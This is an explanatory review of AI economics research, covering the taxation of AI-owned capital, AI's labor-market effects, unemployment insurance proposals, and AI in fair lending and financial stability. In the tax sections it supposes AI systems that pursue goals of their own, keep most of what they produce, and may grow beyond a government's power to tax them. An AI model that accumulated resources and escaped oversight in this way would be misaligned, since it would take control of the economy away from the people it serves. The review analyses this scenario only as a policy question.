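In the second stage, people no longer consume most of what the economy produces. AI systems run companies and put nearly all the proceeds into data centers, power plants and further growth. The systems may be pursuing goals of their own, or they may belong to a few owners so rich that they have little left to buy. Either way, taxes on wages or consumption miss most of the economy, so the government has to tax the AI systems' capital, including its normal return.

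Korinek and Lockwood compare this capital to a growing tree. If people harvest too much now, the tree grows slowly and there is less for them later. If they harvest too little, they go without for the sake of a distant future. In the model, an AI system owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals. The government taxes the rest at a constant rate and gives the revenue to people, who have no other income. What remains becomes the next year's capital. The best tax rate is:

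τ\*ₖ = 1 − β

The symbol τ\*ₖ is the optimal tax rate on the AI system's capital, and β is the weight that people give to well-being one year from now compared with today. If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the tax rate is 4 percent. More patient people have a higher β and should choose a lower tax.

The 4 percent tax takes more than 4 percent of the year's gain because it applies to everything the AI system has left after its own spending, including the capital it started with. Suppose the system starts the year with $100 billion and has $120 billion after that spending. The tax is 4 percent of $120 billion, or $4.8 billion. That is 24 percent of the year's $20 billion gain, somewhat more than the 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits. The remaining $115.2 billion continues to grow.

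The simple rule also depends on a particular assumption about how people value consumption, under which the growth rate has no effect on the best tax. Korinek and Lockwood give a more general version in a footnote:

τ\*ₖ = 1 − β^σ (γA)^(σ−1)

The symbol σ measures how willing people are to put off consumption when waiting pays more. The term γA is the factor by which the capital grows in a year before tax, after the AI system's own spending, so it is 1.2 in the example. The simple rule applies when σ equals 1. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 more realistic, and with σ at 0.5 the best rate rises to about 11 percent. People would then receive $12.7 billion in the first year instead of $4.8 billion. But the capital would grow by about 7 percent a year instead of 15, and after about 14 years people would receive more under the lower tax. By the paper's own reasoning, 11 percent is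 a better guide than the 4 percent in its introduction.

The choice of β is partly ethical. The paper adapts Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving, and Ramsey thought it wrong to give later generations' well-being less weight merely because it comes later. With β at 0.99, the simple rule gives a tax of 1 percent, and people alive today would receive very little.

### Robot taxes, token taxes and public funds

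The verdict on the AI taxes that others have proposed differs between the two stages. It depends mostly on whether a tax falls on equipment or on a service that someone consumes.

| Proposal | Verdict of Korinek and Lockwood |
|---|---|
| Tax on owning or operating robots | A fallback in the first stage, because it discourages investment; useful in the second for robots that AI systems own |
| Tax on computing power | The same, with a larger role in the second stage, when computing power is the AI systems' main asset |
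| Tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models produce | Suitable in the first stage if only final consumers pay it |
| Tax on robot or digital services to consumers | Suitable in the first stage, through existing sales taxes or VAT |
| Sovereign wealth fund, a public fund that would own shares in AI companies | Worth starting before the first stage |
| Windfall clause, a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits | Also worth adopting early |

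Korinek and Lockwood argue against taxing computing power today, comparing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." AI companies would welcome that conclusion, and Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, but economists have commonly argued against taxing the tools of production since the 1970s. In work with Joseph Stiglitz, however, Korinek supports taxing technology that replaces workers, because such taxes can steer companies toward inventions that make workers more productive. This only works while human labor still has considerable value.

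A business exemption from a token tax would be hard to enforce. A freelance designer may use the same chatbot subscription for client work and vacation plans, and the tax office would have to decide which use was for business.

The public fund and the windfall clause act as insurance. They pay little if AI has less effect than expected, but a great deal if it transforms the economy and tax revenue from wages falls. To set up the fund, the government must first find the money to buy the shares, and it would then own part of an industry that it regulates. A windfall clause costs the public nothing, but it depends on the company keeping its promise.

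### Objections to the tax plan

Many economists doubt that AI will replace most labor. Anthropic describes forecasts ranging from Acemoglu's, with modest growth from higher productivity, to a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output doubles and wages collapse. If Acemoglu is right, the second stage will never come. Even so, little of the paper's advice for the present depends on the extreme scenario. Korinek and Lockwood point out that taxes on wages and on consumption have fairly similar effects in today's economy, so shifting from one to the other would do limited harm if AI turned out to matter less.

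Capital flight is a harder problem for the second stage. The model has only one government, so capital cannot move abroad. In reality, an owner who lost a quarter of each year's gain to tax could build the next data center in another country. Korinek and Lockwood call for international coordination to prevent tax avoidance and double taxation, but a country that stayed out of the agreement could attract a large part of the industry. Consumption taxes have the advantage that governments can collect them where the customer lives, regardless of where the computers are.

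The paper includes slower investment, since its harvesting rule accounts for both today's revenue and lost growth. But it leaves out part of the likely response to a tax, because the AI system in the model spends the same share of its resources on its own goals at every tax rate. A real company could move assets into untaxed uses or hide them, so the same rate would bring in less than the model predicts.

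The model also assumes that the government can still collect taxes. A state that depends on a few AI companies, or on AI systems that own nearly everything, may be unable to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood come closest to addressing this problem when they suggest that early public ownership could delay the second stage and give governments an institution for sharing the gains. That is a good reason to decide who owns the capital before labor's share of income falls very far.

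### What has happened to jobs so far

The center has also published some of the best evidence that AI's effects on the labor market have been small so far. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studies Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes two surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful.

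Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing changes in pay and hours between people who adopted chatbots and people who did not. If pay rose by 5 percent in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. They made the same comparison between workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT launched, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result also held for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

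Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers had new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Some workers who adopted chatbots moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the puzzle economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987, that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

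Such a comparison can miss a drop in pay or hiring that AI causes for everyone in an occupation, because adopters and non-adopters change together and the estimate stays near zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release was also only late 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves were widely used.

More recent American data look worse for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records on millions of workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Base pay has changed less than employment, so a study of wages alone could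 miss the problem.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues caution on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website (2026) that they cannot say how much of the gap AI caused. Other evidence suggests that AI is not the cause. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That seems too dismissive of a gap that keeps growing in such a large dataset, although its cause is still uncertain.

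The cost of adoption may help explain why the effects have been small. In an August 2024 paper for the center, Martin Fleming, Wensu Li and Neil Thompson wrote about the "last mile" problem of adapting a general AI model to a particular firm's needs. A company that would save $50,000 a year has little reason to spend $500,000 adapting a model, even if the model could do the job. These costs can delay job losses for years, but they may fall as AI gets better at adapting itself.

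None of this settles whether transformative AI will arrive. One would expect small effects from chatbots in 2024 whether AI is an ordinary technology or an early version of something much more powerful.

### Help for displaced workers

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) adds details and cost estimates to what Brookings presents as a new way to protect workers from disruption by AI.

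Policymakers would have to decide who qualifies for any such insurance. If it covers only people who lost their jobs to AI, someone has to establish the cause, which Brynjolfsson and his colleagues could not do even with millions of payroll records. Covering everyone who loses a job avoids that problem but costs more. The United States has tried limiting aid to one cause of job loss with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program from the 1960s for workers displaced by trade. It failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

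Broad programs also miss people. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 government report finding that almost 75 percent of unemployed people who may have been eligible for benefits did not apply. Some found the rules confusing or the application too complicated. Enrolling people automatically would probably help more of them than a larger benefit.

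If a payroll tax funds the insurance, revenue falls just when claims rise, the same problem Korinek and Lockwood describe for the whole government. Revenue from a tax on consumption or rent would hold up better if AI displaced many workers, though the choice of tax would hardly matter if it displaced few.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of the safety net. They argue that such programs have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. That risk is real when benefits last a long time and jobs are available. The objection is weaker in a deep slump, or in an economy with transformative AI, where there may be few jobs to return to.

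The main proposal in Congress, described in Blake (2026), *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, builds on the existing system. Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the bill in October 2026, a week before Litan's plan came out. It would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and allow 52 weeks of benefits, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Because the longer benefits depend on the unemployment rate, nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. But the longer benefits would do little for young people who can't find a first office job while overall unemployment stays low.

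In Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (September 2026), Ben-Ishai and Thompson argue that AI will affect some workers much more than others, so policy should be targeted and adaptable instead of sweeping. Current evidence supports this approach, since the clearest warning sign is confined to one age group in certain occupations. But targeting requires the government to recognize the affected groups early, while economists still disagree about whether AI has harmed anyone. Targeting would also make less sense with transformative AI, which by definition could do almost everyone's job.

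Transition insurance and better unemployment benefits would help even if AI doesn't replace human labor, because people also lose jobs to recessions, trade and older kinds of automation. Taxes on rent and less evasion of sales taxes would be useful in any economy. A public fund that invests in AI companies could earn an ordinary return even if AI falls short of expectations. Very high consumption taxes make sense only if labor's share of income falls far, which could happen before machines can do every job. The harvesting tax makes sense only if the whole scenario happens, including AI systems keeping most of what they produce. If a government imposed it on today's data centers, it would slow investment, as Korinek and Lockwood warn, while most of the income the tax is meant to reach would still be going to people the government already taxes.

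## AI in lending and financial markets

### Credit scores and fair-lending law

Algorithms already help decide who gets a loan. When someone applies for a credit card or a mortgage, a US lender usually checks their credit score, most often one from FICO. The score is based on Equifax, Experian and TransUnion's records of how people have repaid earlier debts. Borrowers with higher scores can get more kinds of loans and lower interest rates.

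People who have never borrowed have no credit history, and without one it is hard to get a first loan. In *AI for good*, a paper for the center, Koide (2022) reported that almost 50 million Americans had too little credit history for the most widely used scores. Another 57 million had low, or "subprime," scores. Black consumers were nearly twice as likely as white consumers to be in one of these groups. Credit records also contain many errors. In the Brookings podcast interview *Will AI democratize financial services?* (2025), Klein said that an unpaid phone bill belonging to another Aaron Klein in New Jersey had held down his score for ten years.

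Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all types of credit and bars discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages. *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators* (Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of discrimination that regulators then read both laws as banning. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently based on a protected trait or a close stand-in for it. Disparate impact occurs, with or without intent, when a rule that is neutral on its face harms a protected group more than others, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet in a less harmful way.

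Suppose a bank rejects anyone who has spent less than three years in the same job, and that this excludes 40 percent of women and 25 percent of men. The bank can defend the rule by showing that time in a job predicts repayment. But if a one-year minimum predicts repayment just as well and excludes 20 percent of women and 18 percent of men, the defense fails and the bank has to change its rule.

Lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. That is fairly easy with a traditional formula, which gives each variable a fixed weight. It is harder with a machine-learning model, which may combine hundreds of variables, because the effect of one can depend on the values of many others.

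### Klein's framework

In 2020 Klein proposed a way to judge such models in Brookings' *Reducing bias in AI-based financial services*, which the AIET Initiative published, not the center. He argues that policymakers should compare a new model with the present system and not with an ideal one. He draws a graph with accuracy on one axis and bias on the other, and puts the present system where the axes cross. Every new technology then falls into one of four areas:

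| Compared with the present system | Klein's examples | His view |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, less biased | Judging applicants by the money in their bank accounts | Promising, though some cases could do new harm |
| More accurate, more biased | Data that stand in for race, such as the television channels a person watches | Society should not accept more bias |
| Less accurate, less biased | Bans on using genetic data or gender to price insurance | Lawmakers should decide before companies widely use the data |
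| Less accurate, more biased | Models that learn from faulty data | Industry, regulators and consumer groups should all oppose them |

Klein's best example of an improvement is cash-flow underwriting, in which the lender looks at an applicant's bank balance over time, often a year. Early research by FinRegLab, which Koide heads, found that this predicted repayment better than a FICO score, and that using both worked better still. Cash-flow underwriting also raises few legal problems, because lenders may already consider income and wealth. But Koide notes that this research did not involve machine learning. The improvement came from better information, so it supports Klein's case for new data more than his case for AI.

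The harder cases involve proxies, variables that indirectly reveal a protected trait. Manju Puri of Duke University and her co-authors found that whether people's email addresses contain their names helps predict whether they will repay a loan. This seemingly harmless variable could indirectly reveal race, because other research has shown that people with distinctively Black names face discrimination, which may give some of them a reason to leave their names out. Machine learning makes such proxies harder to control because it finds ones that nobody thought to look for. Marital status, for example, is protected under ECOA, but in the 2025 interview Klein said bankers had told him of models that flagged certain customers as credit risks and turned out to be detecting divorces.

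The genetic example fits the graph poorly. If insurers have never used genetic data, a ban doesn't reduce their accuracy or change the system. California's ban on using gender to price car insurance is a better example, because insurers had to give up information they were already using.

### The double standard

Klein's evidence of bias in the present system comes from home loans, for which lenders must record race. On average, Black homebuyers had credit scores 57 points lower than white homebuyers, and Hispanic homebuyers had scores 33 points lower. More than one in five Black homebuyers scored below 620, compared with one in nine Hispanic homebuyers and one in 19 white homebuyers.

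Such gaps do not by themselves make a score illegal. According to Koide, the median white household had eight times the wealth of the median Black household in 2019, so many Black borrowers have less to fall back on if they lose a job. A score could predict defaults accurately and still reproduce that inequality. Whether it was lawful would depend on the business need and the available alternatives.

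Klein objects that nobody holds FICO scores to this test. Lenders may use them despite their correlation with race, while any new kind of data has to pass the test. He calls this a double standard that protects a biased system from less biased competitors. Akinwumi and colleagues see no legal basis for exempting credit scores that lenders buy from outside companies. If they are right, the double standard comes from how regulators have enforced the law, and regulators could end it by testing the old scores as strictly as the new ones.

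Klein concedes that a lender cannot defend a discriminatory model in court by showing that the previous one was worse. For example, a lender's current score might wrongly reject 30 of every 100 creditworthy Black applicants and 20 of every 100 creditworthy white applicants, and a new model might lower these numbers to 22 and 16. If another model were just as accurate but wrongly rejected only 17 and 15, the disparate-impact test would require the lender to use that one. A rule that required only improvement over the current score would let the lender use the first new model.

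The law may also block fewer improvements than Klein suggests. A lender could use the second model if it met a business need and no fairer model would also meet that need. In practice, though, a lender can rarely be sure that a regulator won't find a fairer one, because developers can build a huge number of models from the same data.

Comparing AI lending with the current system can also miss new harms. Klein imagines an AI system that uses payments to doctors, internet searches and membership in a Facebook group to infer that someone has cancer. Illness often leads to financial trouble, so the system might predict defaults well, and it might even be less biased overall than credit scores. But it would make borrowing more expensive for people because they were sick, which Klein thinks the public would reject. He does not offer a rule for such cases. He opposes any increase in bias, but leaves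 open how much existing bias society should tolerate in exchange for progress.

### Searching for fairer models

In a December 2021 paper for the Economic Studies program, Akinwumi and colleagues wanted regulators to make lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. Bank examiners would also look for these alternatives, and the search would include scores and models from outside suppliers. They also recommended testing for disparate impact at each stage of a model's development.

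Akinwumi and colleagues also call for more useful rejection notices. The official sample notice includes reasons such as "limited credit experience," which don't tell applicants what to do next. They suggest telling applicants which change would most improve their chances. They also want lenders to ask all applicants about their race, as mortgage lenders already do. ECOA's rules prohibit the question for other loans, so lenders have to estimate race from surnames and addresses before they can test a model for bias.

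Two of the five authors, John Merrill and Kareem Saleh, ran FairPlay, which sells software for checking compliance with fair-lending law. They disclosed this, but a duty to search for fairer models would bring business to companies like theirs.

Koide describes experiments that help show whether such a search would work. FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, built four models for approving credit cards, ranging from a traditional formula with more than forty variables to a neural network with several hundred. The researchers then used software from seven companies and open-source tools to explain the models' decisions. To check an explanation, they changed the variables that a tool had identified and measured how far the model's prediction moved. If missed payments caused a rejection, changing them should move the prediction more than changing randomly chosen variables.

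Some tools passed these tests, but none was best at everything, and even good tools sometimes ranked different variables as most important. Two lenders using the same model but different tools could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for a rejection.

The clearest result was about bias. Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce disparities by removing the variables that cause the largest ones or changing their weight. In FinRegLab's tests, this had little effect on disparities and often made the model much less accurate. Software that generated many alternative models did better. It found some that approved more minority applicants and wrongly rejected fewer of them, with a modest loss of accuracy.

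These tests did show Klein's trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it was small. This is good evidence for doing the search that Akinwumi and colleagues wanted, although it comes from one type of loan and relies on estimates of each person's race.

The law makes such a search harder because some of the software uses race while building the model, which a court might consider disparate treatment even if the finished model does not use an applicant's race. Akinwumi and colleagues asked regulators to say when this use of race was allowed, and Koide raised the same question eight months later.

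### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the October 2025 Brookings interview, Klein said the Biden administration had worried so much about the risks of new technology that it protected the old system. He feared the Trump administration would allow innovation without protecting consumers, partly because it was cutting funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes the rules under ECOA.

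Klein proposed what he calls greenhouses, in which a company would try a new lending product on volunteers while regulators and consumer groups watched. The company would have some legal protection if the product failed, and a successful product could be sold more widely. The trial would produce evidence about bias before millions of people depended on a model. Klein compares this to a drug trial, but a drug trial ends with a regulator deciding whether the drug is safe and effective, and he does not say what standard a loan product would have to meet.

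About a month later, the CFPB proposed to abandon disparate impact, the main standard available. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in April 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. The rule states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its own work and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

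Other agencies made similar changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026.

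The courts may still reject the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026. Its president, Lisa Rice, who co-wrote the 2021 policy agenda, called the rule the "deliberate dismantling" of fifty years of law, according to WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB*. The alliance says its fellow plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company whose software FinRegLab had tested. SolasAI could lose customers if lenders no longer have to check for disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group brought a second suit in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

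Mortgage borrowers have separate protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and a CFPB rule about ECOA cannot change that. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and small-business loans. Some states are also setting their own rules. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders toward decisions based on race. Akinwumi and colleagues had asked regulators to settle a similar question.

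For most loans other than mortgages, the federal rule removes the double standard Klein described, because federal regulators no longer apply the test to either old scores or new data. But Klein wanted a different standard, and the CFPB has left none for unintentional bias. A lender that adopts a more accurate and more biased model, a combination Klein said society should not accept, may now have little to fear from federal regulators. It is still illegal to use race or deliberately use a proxy for it, but intent is hard to prove when software chose the variables.

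The change also weakens an incentive to look for fairer models. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* argues that disparate-impact liability leads developers to test their systems for bias and correct it. FinRegLab's results support that argument, since fairer models were available but someone had to look for them. Lenders have a commercial reason to find good borrowers whom they now reject, but less reason to choose a fairer model that is slightly less accurate.

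### Fraud, bank supervision and financial stability

Klein is more optimistic about AI that detects fraud. No bank can have an employee check every payment, but software can warn customers when they are about to send money to an account that has already drawn complaints. In May 2025, the center held an event on the subject, *Artificial intelligence for good*, with speakers from Block, JPMorgan Chase and FinRegLab. Brookings receives donations from Block and from JPMorgan Chase's foundation.

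Fraud detection can raise the same fairness problems as lending. Akinwumi and colleagues warn that some lenders use "fraud" models to reject people before they count as applicants. Some of these models actually predict whether the person will repay. Suppose 100 Black people apply for a loan. The fraud model removes 20, and the lender then rejects 30 of the other 80. The lender records a rejection rate of 37.5 percent, although it turned away half of the people who applied.

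Financial stability is a different concern, because the danger comes from many firms making the same mistake at once. If investment funds use similar models, bad news may lead them all to sell together, and the resulting fall in prices can trigger more selling. Banks that buy AI from the same supplier could also suffer the same failure at once. The center's closest work on this is Vipra and Korinek's warning about many businesses building on one model, though that warning was not mainly about banks.

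Brookings as a whole has been more visible than the center on AI in finance. In June 2024 it held a two-day conference on AI with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of US regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, gave the keynote, according to the Treasury Department's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Brookings' *AI and financial stability* describes discussions there of herd behavior in markets and dependence on shared suppliers. The event shows Brookings can bring senior regulators together, but it is weak evidence of the center's influence on them.

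In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published a report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI in finance, including banks' dependence on a small number of suppliers. The board found that many authorities had only begun this monitoring. Vipra and Korinek explain why dependence on a few suppliers is dangerous, while the board's report covers the information regulators would need to notice it in time.

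Bank supervisors in the United States already have guidance on the risks of relying on models. In 2021 Akinwumi and colleagues asked them to extend it to cover discrimination as well as financial losses. When the agencies revised the guidance in April 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have since urged Congress to take the opposite approach. In November 2026 Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr spoke about the possible effects of AI on financial stability, noting that it was his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).
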